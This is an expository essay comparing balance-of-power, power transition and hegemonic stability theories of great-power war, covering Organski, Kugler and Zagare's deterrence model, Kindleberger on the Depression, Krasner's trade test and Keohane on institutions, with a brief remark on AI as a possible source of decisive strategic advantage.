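# Power transition and hegemonic stability theories as rivals to balance-of-power theory

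## Balance or preponderance: the question and its terms

Balance-of-power theory and power transition theory are two explanations of why great powers go to war. Balance-of-power theorists hold that peace is most secure when no state or coalition is strong enough to dominate the others. Power transition theorists hold that it is most secure when one state has a large lead, and that the danger comes when a dissatisfied rival closes the gap. Hegemonic stability theorists side with power transition theorists on this question because they think an orderly world needs a leading state able and willing to set and maintain the rules. The modern dispute dates from 1958, when the political scientist A. F. K. Organski attacked balance-of-power theory in his textbook *World Politics*.

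The two theories lead to opposite advice. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on the statistical study of conflict, compares their prescriptions. A government that believes in balancing should keep level with its peers and stop any of them from amassing too much military strength. A leading state that believes in power transition theory should keep its lead and offer rising powers concessions in proportion to their growth, so that they have less to resent. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein, in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, concluded from the theory that the United States should resist any erosion of its predominance. A balance-of-power theorist would expect that predominance to frighten other states into arming and combining against the United States.

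People now ask this question about artificial intelligence because some researchers think it could give one company or state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep that position. The old dispute then becomes whether such a lead would bring calm or drive rivals to attack before it was complete.

### The case for a balance

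Hans Morgenthau set out balance-of-power theory in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), and Kenneth Waltz rebuilt it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Both were realists, members of a school that starts from anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government, whether or not there is disorder. A state under attack has no police to call, so it must provide for its own safety, which realists call self-help. Waltz expected states to balance wherever the order is anarchic and, in a phrase quoted at E-International Relations, "populated by units wishing to survive".

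States can balance against a stronger power in two ways. A state can build up its own strength, as the Soviet Union did when it raced to test an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Or it can add other states' strength to its own by alliance, as Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did against Napoleon in 1813. Morgenthau traced the struggle for power to human nature, and thought that whether a balance formed depended a good deal on the skill of statesmen. Waltz thought balances would form even if no government wanted one, because each state that fears the strongest power and acts on that fear pushes the system back towards equality.

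Balance-of-power theory combines the claim that balances tend to form with the claim that a balance, once it exists, prevents great wars. Waltz argued mainly for the first. A historian could accept it and still doubt the second, since states have often restored a balance by fighting. Organski and balance-of-power theorists disagree mostly about the second.

Equality is supposed to keep the peace by lowering a potential attacker's chance of winning. Suppose a government values a province at 100 and expects a war over it to bring losses of 60, whether or not it wins. If its chance of winning is 90%, the war is worth 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30, and it attacks. If its neighbour arms until the chance is 50%, the war is worth −10, and it does not attack. If the neighbour also gains an ally who brings the chance down to 30%, the war is worth −30. On this view, preponderance is dangerous because it makes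 aggression worthwhile, and weak states can change that only by arming or forming alliances.

However, this calculation leaves out the neighbour's choice. A state with a 10% chance of holding its province has good reason to hand it over, or to accept terms, without a battle. War requires both sides to prefer fighting to the best offer available. It is not obvious that lopsided odds make this more common than even odds do, and Organski thought they made it less common.

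### Three assumptions Organski rejected

Organski's first objection was to the idea that international politics is anarchic. There is no world government, but Organski thought that states live in a hierarchy, with a dominant power at the top that largely wrote the rules and most others following them most of the time. According to a summary at the University of Hawaii, below the dominant state are the great powers, which are its potential rivals but also help run the system, and below them are the middle powers, which matter in their own regions. In such a hierarchy, the strongest state's lead helps sustain the order, and other states do not automatically treat that lead as a threat.

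The second assumption was that states maximise power, which would make every state resent every stronger one. Organski thought instead that states care about what they get out of the existing order, and that a state content with its share will accept another's lead. Canada has lived for well over a century beside a far stronger neighbour without trying to match its army or recruiting allies against it. The objection applies more strongly to Morgenthau than to Waltz, who thought states seek security first and power only as a means to it. But unlike Organski, Waltz expected a large concentration of power to make other states insecure whatever its owner intended.

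The third was that power shifts mainly through alliances. Diplomats can rearrange alliances in a few months, and much of the classical writing on the balance assumes that statesmen shift power this way. Organski looked instead at changes inside countries: population growth, industrialisation, and the government's ability to raise taxes and mobilise people. The United States passed Britain in economic size in the late nineteenth century by growing at home, and treaties between other countries would have made little difference. Because countries grow at uneven rates, new powers keep rising whether or not anyone balances against them. Waltz had a partial answer, since building up one's own economy also counts as balancing, but industrialising takes too long to help a state meet an immediate crisis.

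Both sides think a shifting distribution of power is dangerous, but they disagree about which shifts to fear. Balance-of-power theorists worry about one state pulling away from the rest, while Organski worried about a dissatisfied state catching up with the leading one.

### The terms

Preponderance means that one state is much more powerful than any other single state, as the United States was in the 1990s after the Soviet Union collapsed. Parity means that two states are roughly equal in power. Many statistical tests count two states as being at parity if the weaker has at least 80% of the stronger's power.

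Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating parity with a balance of power. Parity is a relation between two states, while a balance concerns the whole system, including coalitions. Suppose one state has 100 units of power and three others have 50 each, so that the three together have 150. A balance-of-power theorist who trusts the three to combine would call that system balanced. A power transition theorist would see a preponderant state with no challenger near it. Both might predict peace, but for different reasons, so an observer could not tell from a long peace which of them was right.

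Polarity is the number of great powers. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, with five or six of them; the Cold War was bipolar; the 1990s were unipolar. Hierarchy is a ranking in which the state at the top sets rules that others follow. In 1944 the United States led the design of the Bretton Woods monetary system, and for a quarter of a century most of the non-communist world fixed its currencies to the dollar.

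A preventive war is begun now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, while a pre-emptive war answers an attack thought to be imminent. When Israel struck the Egyptian air force in June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, its government said it was pre-empting an attack. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive, because the United States feared weapons that Iraq might have later, although the Bush administration tended to call it pre-emptive. Only preventive war depends on a long-run shift in power, so it is the kind that matters for these theories.

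A dyad is a pair of states, such as France and Germany. Most statistical tests use one dyad in one year as the unit of observation, so five great powers provide ten observations a year. Researchers who want to know which side started a fight use directed dyads, which count France against Germany and Germany against France separately, so the same five powers provide twenty.

### What each position predicts

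The dispute has more than two sides. The economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientist Robert Gilpin developed the idea of the hegemon, the leading state that sets and maintains international rules. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that a leading state that fears decline is the most likely to start a major war.

| Position | Who starts the war | At what distribution of power | What policy follows |
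|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Morgenthau, Waltz) | The stronger state, because it expects to win | Preponderance that no coalition can check | Arm and ally against the strongest state; let nobody pull away |
| Power transition (Organski) | A dissatisfied challenger | Parity between the challenger and the dominant power | Preserve the dominant power's lead; make concessions to rising states |
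| Hegemonic stability (Gilpin, Kindleberger) | For Gilpin, the challenger or the declining hegemon | A hegemon whose lead has shrunk while the rules still reflect its old strength | Keep a hegemon able to pay for order, or trim its commitments to its means |
| Preventive war (Copeland) | The leading military power, once it expects deep decline | The leader still ahead, but with worse to come | Slow the leader's decline and calm its fears about the future |

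Kindleberger shares a row with Gilpin but wrote about economic collapse, above all the Depression of the 1930s, and offered no theory of who starts wars. Organski and Copeland disagree most sharply about the aggressor. Both expect war when power is shifting, but Organski blames the rising state and Copeland the declining one. Copeland and the balance-of-power theorists both identify the stronger state as the aggressor, but Copeland's leader attacks because it fears decline, and a leader confident of its future would not have that reason to fight.

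### Measuring power

Testing any of these predictions requires a way to measure power. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as A's ability to make B act differently than B otherwise would. This is a good definition, but it is nearly useless for gathering data because nobody can observe what B would otherwise have done. Morgenthau instead listed nine elements of power, including geography, industrial capacity, population, national morale and the quality of diplomacy, and researchers have mostly kept the ones they can count.

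The simplest count is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. It captures the capacity to build armed forces, whether or not a state has built them. The commonest measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which dates from work that David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published in 1972. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. For each year the compilers take a state's share of the world total on six indicators: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. CINC is the plain average of the six shares:

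CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A state with 10% of the world's population, 6% of its urban population, 20% of its steel production, 14% of its energy use, 12% of its military spending and 4% of its troops scores 0.11, the average of the six shares.

Equal weights have odd effects. A given share of world steel output counts for as much in 2020 as it did in 1900, and a large, poor population raises a country's score even where the government can do little with it. By 2007 China scored well above the United States on CINC, although the American economy was still about four times as large as China's at market exchange rates. If the theory concerns the moment of overtaking, researchers using CINC would therefore look for a war in a different decade from those using GDP.

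Errors in the raw figures can also matter. The Correlates of War researchers found that somebody had typed 15,200 instead of 1,004 for Russia's military personnel in 2000. Correcting that one entry cut Russia's score for the year from 0.11 to 0.05.

Newer measures are designed to reflect usable strength more closely. In 2020, Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed subtracting the cost of a population's bare subsistence from GDP, leaving the surplus a government could spend on arms. In 2019, Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel trained a machine-learning model on the components of CINC to estimate the chance that one country would beat another. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, all these measures correlate strongly and the choice among them seldom changes a result much. That is reassuring for studies of all countries together, where most of the variation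 lies between very large and very small states. It is less reassuring for power transition theory, which depends on the ranking of the top two or three countries, because measures that correlate strongly worldwide can still disagree about that ranking.

The choice between directed and non-directed dyads can matter more than the choice of index. The same chapter tests dyads from 1816 to 2014, measuring relative power by the ratio of the two states' CINC scores. The outcome is the outbreak of a militarised confrontation, which may fall well short of war. With directed dyads, the stronger a state is relative to the other, the more likely it is to start a confrontation, as balance-of-power theorists expect. But with non-directed dyads, more unequal pairs are less likely to have a confrontation at all, as power transition theorists expect. Both results are statistically significant, and the chapter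 does not reconcile them.

The directed and non-directed tests may not contradict each other, because the first concerns who starts a fight and the second concerns whether there is one. Unequal states may seldom fight, and when they do, the stronger may usually start the fight. Organski would then be right about which distribution of power is dangerous and wrong about which state attacks. But the effects are tiny. In the directed test, doubling a state's relative power raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6%, while being neighbours, by land or across water, multiplies them by about 23. The sample also includes every pair of countries with usable data. Most of these countries have never contended for leadership, and Organski's argument was about the few that have.

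## Power transition theory

In *World Politics*, Organski drew the international hierarchy as a pyramid, with many small powers at the bottom, below the middle powers. A state's level depends on its population, productivity and political capacity. In *Power Transitions*, Tammen, Kugler and colleagues (2000) use political capacity to mean coherence and stability, so a populous country that is falling apart ranks well below a stable one of the same size.

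Organski also sorted states by whether they were satisfied with the existing order. Dissatisfaction is most common at the bottom of the pyramid, where states get the least from the order and have the least power to change it. Most great powers are satisfied, because the dominant power needs their help and gives them a share of the benefits in return. After 1945, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan received American protection and access to the American market, and had little to gain from overturning that arrangement. A few strong states are dissatisfied, usually ones that became powerful after others had set the rules and divided the benefits. Organski expected serious challenges to come only from this group, because other states lack either the strength to fight the dominant power and its allies or a reason to do so.

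More than one order can exist at a time. Organski (1968), in the encyclopedia entry *Power Transition*, distinguished between challengers inside the dominant order, such as the United States when it took over leadership from Britain, and leaders of rival orders, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The distinction helps explain why the United States overtook Britain peacefully, since it wanted to run much the same order. Organski also thought that trade and military ties bind modern states so tightly to their order that they cannot change sides to even up the distribution of power, as eighteenth-century kings could. That claim was too strong, since China was a Soviet ally in 1950, fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 and was working with the United States against Moscow a few years later.

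Critics doubt that there has usually been a dominant power. According to *Lost in transition*, a critique of the theory, no state has been able to arrange the international system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense for any extended period. Organski's favourite example of a dominant power was Britain from 1815 to 1914. Britain ruled the seas and led world trade, but it had little say when Prussia remade the map of Europe by beating Austria in 1866 and France in 1871. A power transition theorist can answer that the dominant power only needs more influence over the rules than any other state, but the less control it has, the less a challenger stands to gain by replacing it.

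### Why large latecomers overtake

Organski originally used "power transition" to describe a change within a country as it industrialised and thereby gained power. Later writers mostly use the phrase for the moment when one state passes another in power, which is better called an overtaking.

Organski divided the domestic change into stages, though he admitted that the process is continuous. In the stage of potential power, most people farm for subsistence, capital is scarce and the government is inefficient, so even a huge population yields little usable strength. His example was India in the 1960s, which other governments already treated with some deference because of what it might become. In the stage of transitional growth, industry raises output, death rates fall, the population grows quickly and a larger bureaucracy extends its control over the country. Nationalism is often strong,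 and power rises fastest in this stage. In the stage of maturity, a country keeps getting richer, but more slowly, and it loses power relative to any large country still in transitional growth.

Because countries industrialise at different dates, their growth spurts come one after another. Population then determines how large each economy can become. Suppose an early industrialiser has 50 million people who each produce 100 units a year, for a total of 5,000 million units. A latecomer has 200 million people who each produce 10 units, for a total of 2,000 million. The latecomer will draw level when its output per person reaches a quarter of the leader's. If its economy grows at 6% a year and the leader's at 2%, that takes about 24 years. The leader could lose its place even if it made no policy mistakes in that time, because no domestic policy would add 150 million people to its population.

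This reasoning let Organski look past China's deep poverty in 1958. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that he foresaw China's rise in the original book but was cautious about predicting a war over it. However, a latecomer can slow down before it reaches the top. Duan and Lan (2025), in *Asia's power transition is a process, not an event*, cite China's slowing growth and shrinking population as reasons to doubt that it will ever surpass the United States.

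Organski limited the theory to the period from about 1750 until industrialisation is complete worldwide, which he guessed might be around 2050. He conceded that balance-of-power theory may fit the earlier period better, because there were many states of similar strength and kings gained power mainly by diplomacy and conquest. He also guessed that automation might strengthen mature powers further and prolong their lead, before eventually doing away with the nation-state. Later researchers have largely ignored the starting date. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg, 2009) cites work by Woosang Kim that traces transition wars back to the 1600s. If Kim is right, industrialisation cannot be the whole explanation, since shifts in power led to war before it began.

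### The Kugler–Zagare model

Organski's account identifies the states that might fight, but many overtakings pass without a war. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) presents a model to distinguish the overtakings that are likely to lead to war. Jacek Kugler was Organski's main collaborator, and Frank Zagare is a game theorist.

A dominant power, A, and a challenger, B, can each leave the status quo alone or challenge it, which gives four outcomes that each side ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table gives the rankings when A and B are at parity and both are dissatisfied, and the same situation as B's leaders see it if they overrate their own strength.

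| Outcome | Actual rankings at parity (A, B) | Rankings as an overconfident B sees them (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither challenges | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A challenges and B gives way | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| B challenges and A gives way | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Both challenge: war | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |

The actual rankings are those of the prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides chose once, simultaneously and without looking ahead, both would challenge, because challenging is better for each whatever the other does. Kugler and Zagare instead assume that the game starts at the status quo and that each side anticipates the replies to its move. B ranks winning without a fight highest, at 4. But A prefers war to giving way, so B expects a challenge to lead to war, which it ranks 2. B ranks the status quo 3, so it does not challenge, and A reasons the same way. Two equal and dissatisfied states can therefore remain at peace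 if both judge the situation correctly.

Attitudes to risk can change this. Kugler and Zagare assume that risk-acceptant leaders exaggerate their own strength and that risk-averse leaders exaggerate their opponent's. At parity, a risk-acceptant B believes it has already overtaken A and that A would therefore rather give way than fight. B challenges, expecting its best outcome. If A's leaders see the situation accurately, they resist and war follows. If they are risk-averse, they also believe B is stronger, and they give way.

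A satisfied state ranks the status quo first, so it cannot gain from any sequence of moves. Two satisfied states therefore never fight in the model, even at exact parity and even if both have reckless leaders. This follows from the definition of "satisfied" and doesn't require a model, but it is useful because it directs attention to the political relationship between two states when their power is equal.

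Kugler and Zagare then follow the pair through five stages, from A's preponderance to B's:

1. A is preponderant, and B can barely hurt it. If A wants something, B yields.
2. A is still superior, but B can now make a war costly. B would resist a demand from A but is too weak to press its own, and A, being satisfied, makes none. There is peace, however aggrieved or reckless B may be.
3. A and B are at parity. There is war if one of them is both dissatisfied and risk-acceptant and the other is not risk-averse. Otherwise there is peace, or one side gives way.
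4. B is now superior and still dissatisfied. Unless its leaders are risk-averse, it presses its demands. A gives way unless its own leaders are risk-acceptant, in which case there is war.
5. B is preponderant, and A yields.

The model predicts that a weaker challenger will wait in the second stage, whereas Organski originally held that challengers attack shortly before they draw level. Which view is right depends on the historical data. Japan does not fit the model's prediction well. Duan and Lan note that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor from a position of weakness, and its economy in 1941 was a small fraction of America's. Japanese leaders hoped that the United States would settle for a compromise peace after early defeats. The model can accommodate leaders who overestimate their position by one stage, but Japan took a larger gamble than that would explain.

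State A is ahead in the second stage and state B in the fourth, but in both stages the leader cannot win a war without heavy losses. The model treats the second stage as safe and the fourth as dangerous because it assumes that A likes the existing order and B does not. Kugler and Zagare acknowledge that a dominant power could be dissatisfied with the order it created, which would make the second stage as unstable as the fourth.

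### The dispute over nuclear parity

Kugler and Zagare concluded from their model of nuclear rivals that nuclear parity, where each side can destroy the other, is less stable than nuclear preponderance, where one side has an overwhelming advantage and the other can hardly retaliate. Most nuclear strategists reject this conclusion.

The usual view goes back to the strategist Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1946 that the destruction from a nuclear war would deter anyone from starting one. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito later put this into a diagram. Each government has some level of expected damage above which it will not start a war. One axis shows the damage A can do to B, and the other shows the damage B can do to A. In a cone-shaped region between the axes, both governments expect more damage than they will accept, so neither attacks. Bigger arsenals move the two sides deeper into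 the cone and give them a larger margin of safety against technical surprises. On this account, the dangerous years were before about 1974, when the Soviet Union could not yet do enough damage to deter the United States reliably.

Power transition theorists were early sceptics of mutual deterrence, and Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) asked in *Deterrence and the Arms Race* whether it really occurs. Kugler and Zagare argued that leaders compare what they would gain or lose relative to their rival, whether the absolute losses are large or small. In their view, the American lead kept the peace before 1974, and under the parity that followed, peace depended on the temperament of whoever was in charge.

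Kugler and Zagare's best evidence against Brodie and his followers, the classical deterrence theorists, is the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China in the 1960s. The Soviet Union had an enormous nuclear advantage, little attachment to the status quo and, Kugler and Zagare thought, no reason to expect the United States to fight for China. Yet it did not attack, and they argue that classical deterrence theorists can explain this only as luck. But the case is just as hard to explain with their own model, in which a preponderant state leaves a weaker one alone only if the stronger state is satisfied with the status quo. If the Soviet Union was dissatisfied, as they argue, it should have forced China to yield.

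A deterrence theorist would object most to the rankings in the table. Kugler and Zagare assume that at parity each side prefers war to giving way. That may have been true of governments in 1914, but it is hard to believe of a government that expects to lose its cities. Suppose a challenger values a disputed territory at 100 and would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. If its challenge has a 1% chance of leading to war, the expected value of the challenge is negative, since 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1. Even a challenger willing to take risks would have to be very sure that the other side would back down.

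Kugler and Zagare reasonably respond that if both sides really rank war last, neither can credibly threaten it, and whoever makes the first demand should win. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested in 1960 that a threat can still work even if no leader would choose to carry it out, because a crisis may slip out of the leaders' control. That seems to me the more plausible account of how nuclear powers behave in a crisis, though it relies on a worrying risk of accidental war.

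The historical record since 1974 mildly favours the deterrence theorists. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with nuclear parity until 1991 without fighting each other, even though the Soviet stockpile passed the American one in the late 1970s. But Kugler and Zagare also expected peace at parity most of the time, since few leaders of major powers are gamblers. The Soviet economy also never came close to matching America's, so there was no overtaking in Organski's original sense. In *The Continuation of History*, Lemke (1997) found power transition theory consistent with both the long peace after 1945 and the Cold War's quiet end. This supports Organski's emphasis on national growth but is not evidence that nuclear parity is dangerous.

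The two camps also disagree about the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz thought that more nuclear states could mean fewer wars, while Kugler and Zagare expected each new pair of states at parity to add another chance of a very large war. Each camp can cite the 1999 Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought a year after both tested nuclear weapons, but kept small. The dispute is hard to settle partly because nuclear stability does not always bring conventional stability. In Trager's model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Secure arsenals on both sides might therefore prevent nuclear war but make smaller wars more likely.

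Kugler and Zagare recommended a political reconciliation that would give the Soviet Union more reason to value the status quo. They did not recommend that the United States try to regain nuclear superiority, because they thought failed attempts would destroy trust.

### Regional hierarchies

States rarely overtake one another at the top of the world hierarchy, so the theory has few cases. The political scientist Douglas Lemke increased the number by arguing that regions have their own hierarchies. In each, a dominant power shapes the local order, and a dissatisfied neighbour may fight it when the two reach parity, if the great powers stay out.

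It is difficult to decide which states belong to the same hierarchy. According to Fogg, Lemke began with a state's capabilities and reduced them with distance, adjusting for how many miles a day an army could cover on the terrain with the transport of the time. Some of the travel speeds came from missionary records. Lemke put two states in the same hierarchy if each could project enough power to reach the other. Lemke and Suzanne Werner applied this method to South America in 1996, and Lemke later extended it to most of the world outside Europe and North America.

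The Iran-Iraq War, which Tammen and colleagues treat as a regional transition, illustrates the theory. In 1975 Iraq accepted a river border on terms that favoured Iran, then the stronger of the two. After the revolution of 1979 threw Iran's army into disorder, Iraq renounced the agreement and invaded. Iraq had a grievance about rules made when it was weaker, and it acted once the gap in power had closed. But the gap closed largely because Iran's power collapsed, and much less because of the slow industrial growth that Organski emphasized.

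Fogg objects to the cut-offs in Lemke's method, which places two states either in the same hierarchy or in different ones, even though an army's reach declines gradually with distance. The method puts China and India in different hierarchies because of the Himalayas, although they fought a war in 1962. Fogg proposes a continuous measure that combines each state's power with its closeness to the other, so that France and Germany score very high and Oman and Venezuela close to zero. This measure handles the Sino-Indian war better, but if every pair of states counts to some degree, it becomes hard to say what order the challenger is dissatisfied with, and the theory starts to resemble a claim about evenly matched neighbours.

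### Why the dominant power does not strike early

Power transition theorists generally expect a dominant power not to attack a rival that is catching up, even while it still has the advantage. The existing order serves the dominant power's interests, so it has little to gain from a war and much to lose. War is also a poor way to stop a large country from growing, because bombing factories does not remove the population and skills that made them possible. West Germany and Japan, for example, were richer in the 1960s than they had been before the Second World War.

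The argument from satisfaction is incomplete because a government can be fully satisfied with today's order and still fear the one its rival will impose in twenty years. The framework that Kugler and Zagare borrowed from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita takes into account how leaders expect the status quo to change. By that standard, a dominant power that expects a hostile rival to overtake it looks dissatisfied, and in Kugler and Zagare's own model it could then start a war in the second stage.

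American behaviour after 1945 supports the theory. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually end it. Some officials favoured a preventive attack, but President Truman rejected the idea. Broader statistical evidence also supports the theory, though less clearly. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) found that states often have a preventive motive but that it has no consistent effect on the probability of war.

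However, restraint may have more to do with democracy than with dominance. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) argued that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever begun one against a rising challenger. In Organski's account, the dominant powers since 1815 are Britain and the United States, and both had elected governments for most of that time. Those two examples are too few to show whether an authoritarian dominant power would be equally patient. Fogg's data, which cover nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001, also cast doubt on the assumption that the dissatisfied state usually provokes the war. But most of those pairs involve no dominant power, so the data are more relevant to the theory's regional versions than to Organski's original one.

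A dominant power can also try to stop a rival by means short of war. The article *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?* argues that the United States began a preventive competition to halt and reverse China's rise, and that nuclear weapons confine such contests to diplomacy. The American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, introduced in 2022, fit that description, but they came very late, when China's economy was already the second largest in the world.

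Duan's *Power transition in process* (2025) offers three explanations for why dominant powers fail to stop challengers from rising. The future challenger is hard to identify, especially if it is accommodating while it is weak. A dominant power may also take its position for granted and neglect the incentives and legitimacy that keep secondary states on its side. Finally, a third country can draw the dominant power and the challenger together, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s, when fear of Moscow gave the United States a reason to help China.

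Dominant powers have sometimes even helped rising powers grow. Duan and Lan cite the British naval protection and trade concessions that benefited the United States in the nineteenth century, and American encouragement of China's entry into world trade and finance. American policymakers expected China to liberalise as it grew richer. Organski's theory helps explain this support, because trade with a growing country also enriches the dominant power, and a government that expects the newcomer to be satisfied has no reason to hold it back.

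Some psychological evidence seems to contradict Duan's picture of complacency, but the two may concern different kinds of threat. *The Damocles Delusion* reports survey experiments in which respondents in China and the United States imagined leading a country whose neighbour was acquiring nuclear weapons. Those who led a powerful country found the neighbour more threatening than those who led a weak one. A nuclear programme next door is an obvious danger, whereas a trading partner's growth is easy to welcome for decades. A dominant power could overreact to the first and still miss the threat from the second, which would make it an unreliable judge of when its lead was at risk.

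## Hegemonic stability theory and Gilpin's hegemonic war

Power transition theorists assume that most great powers benefit from the dominant power's order. Hegemonic stability theorists ask what the leading state must do to maintain such an order, and what happens when it no longer has the resources to do so. Kindleberger, who had helped design the Marshall Plan, wanted to explain the Great Depression, while Gilpin wanted to explain great wars and the rise and fall of dominant states. The political scientist Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980. Readers have often treated its economic and military halves as a single argument, although one can think that the world economy needs a leader and still doubt that peace requires one.

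### The Depression as a failure of leadership

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so severe because Britain had become too weak to stabilise the world economy, as it had before 1914, while the United States was strong enough but unwilling. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his original statement, which gives the leading country three tasks. It must keep its market open to "distress goods", goods that producers elsewhere are desperate to sell. It must make long-term loans abroad, and lend more when business is bad. In a crisis it must "discount", or lend cash to banks that are running short, taking their assets as security. A later version of the list, in MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger*, adds keeping exchange rates fairly stable and coordinating countries' economic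 policies.

The United States did badly at all three of the original tasks. Kindleberger (1988) recalled in *The 1930s and the 1980s* that the stock market boom of 1928 raised American interest rates and cut off lending to countries that depended on it, including Germany, Australia and Argentina. Lending recovered briefly after the crash, and new foreign bond issues rose from $80 million in the third quarter of 1929 to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but confidence did not return. In June 1930 the United States raised its tariffs, and more than forty countries retaliated. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, the panic spread to Germany, Britain and eventually the United States. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe, and the American and French governments did not see the problem as theirs.

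Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Depression on American monetary policy, but Kindleberger thought their account relied too much on one cause and one country. A more serious rival to his explanation is the gold standard, under which governments fixed their currencies to gold. Tooze, in *How to Mishandle a Crisis*, describes the view that these "golden fetters" spread falling prices from country to country. Britain left gold in 1931 and recovered sooner than France, which held on until 1936. If gold was the main problem, governments could escape it one by one, and generous lending by a leader might only have prolonged a bad system. However, this does not explain why the gold standard had worked well from the 1870s to 1914. Kindleberger credited Britain's leadership, while Tooze puts more weight on the vast imbalances that the First World War created.

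### Why one country might pay for everyone

Kindleberger's general argument is that economic stability is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose that stopping a financial panic costs 100 and saves the world economy 300, and that each country benefits in proportion to its size. A country with half the world's output gains 150, so it will pay the whole 100 even if nobody helps. The other countries free-ride, benefiting without paying. If the world instead consists of ten equal countries, each gains only 30. None will pay 100 alone, so the panic continues, although all ten would be better off if they stopped it together.

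Middle-sized countries fit awkwardly into this account. Kirkus Reviews (1973) quotes Kindleberger describing France as not quite big enough to have responsibility forced on it, but too big to be free to act irresponsibly.

Suppose there are three large countries, each with 30% of world output. Each gains 90 if the panic stops, so none will pay the full cost of about 100 alone. But if they split the cost, each pays about 33 and comes out 57 ahead. Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) argued that the theory depends on ruling out this kind of collective action. He thought a small group could replace a hegemon, and that a hegemon's decline might even help, because the countries catching up with it would have more to lose from disorder. Hovi and Rasch's *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (1986) supported this conclusion but considered Snidal's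 argument for it unsound, and offered a different model.

Snidal's second objection was that many of the benefits are not public goods. A country can close its market to states that close theirs, and a central bank can refuse a loan. From 1947 the United States and its partners exchanged tariff cuts, while the Soviet Union stayed outside and received few of the benefits. A group that can exclude free-riders has less need of a leader willing to support them.

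A small group still has to agree on who pays. In the example, two of the three countries could cover the cost and each still gain 40, so all three would prefer to be the one that stays out. They may resolve this over several years of tariff talks, but in a bank run, as Kindleberger pointed out, a lender of last resort may have to act within hours. Snidal's argument therefore seems stronger for trade than for financial crises.

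### Krasner's test

In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1976) tested the economic half of the theory on trade. He argued that a hegemon has selfish reasons to want open markets. Openness raises the hegemon's income, and speeds its growth as long as the hegemon keeps its technological lead. Openness also gives the hegemon leverage over its trading partners, because trade is a small part of its very large economy and stopping trade would hurt it less than it would hurt them.

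Krasner judged that trade was becoming more open when tariffs fell, when trade grew relative to national income, and when less of it took place inside regional blocs. He measured a state's power by its income per head, the size of its economy, and its shares of world trade and investment.

| Period | The leading economy | What happened to trade | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, gaining ground | It opened | Yes |
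| 1879–1900 | Britain, losing ground | It closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, losing more ground | It opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | The United States, now the strongest | It closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | The United States, dominant | It opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the early 1970s | The United States, losing ground | It opened further, with some new restrictions | No |

The theory fits only three of Krasner's six periods, which is a poor record, and the second period is a doubtful fit. Britain's share of world trade was 2.22 times its nearest rival's in 1880 and 2.17 times in 1890, the year of the data Krasner used for 1900. Its lead in foreign investment grew. Britain lost ground mainly to the United States, in income per head and total output, so the second period fits only if those are the measures that matter.

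Hegemonic stability theory fails worst in the period between the wars, when the strongest economy led the way in raising tariffs. Krasner suggested that the United States may not have been big enough, since its share of world trade in the late 1920s was only 26% above Britain's. But its share was still only 44% above Britain's in 1950, when the Americans were opening up world trade, though by then they had an enormous lead in foreign investment.

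Krasner's own explanation was that policy lags behind power. Free trade strengthened Britain's bankers and exporters and weakened its farmers, so by the time protection might have suited the country, few powerful people wanted it. In the United States, a century of protection had produced both industries that relied on tariffs and congressional committees that gave those industries what they asked for. Only the Depression and a world war changed this. The explanation is convincing as history, but it weakens the theory, because a lag of several decades with no fixed length can reconcile almost any trade policy with almost any distribution of power.

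### Whether institutions can replace a leader

Keohane thought that the rules a hegemon sets up could outlast its dominance. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) asked why governments cooperate through lasting institutions when realists expect conflict. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he accepted that American power helped explain how the post-war institutions began, but argued that governments keep them because they make agreements easier to negotiate and cheating easier to detect. A government that expects to deal with the same partners for decades also has a reason to keep its word. Replacing an institution is difficult, so an imperfect one may survive long after its founder has weakened.

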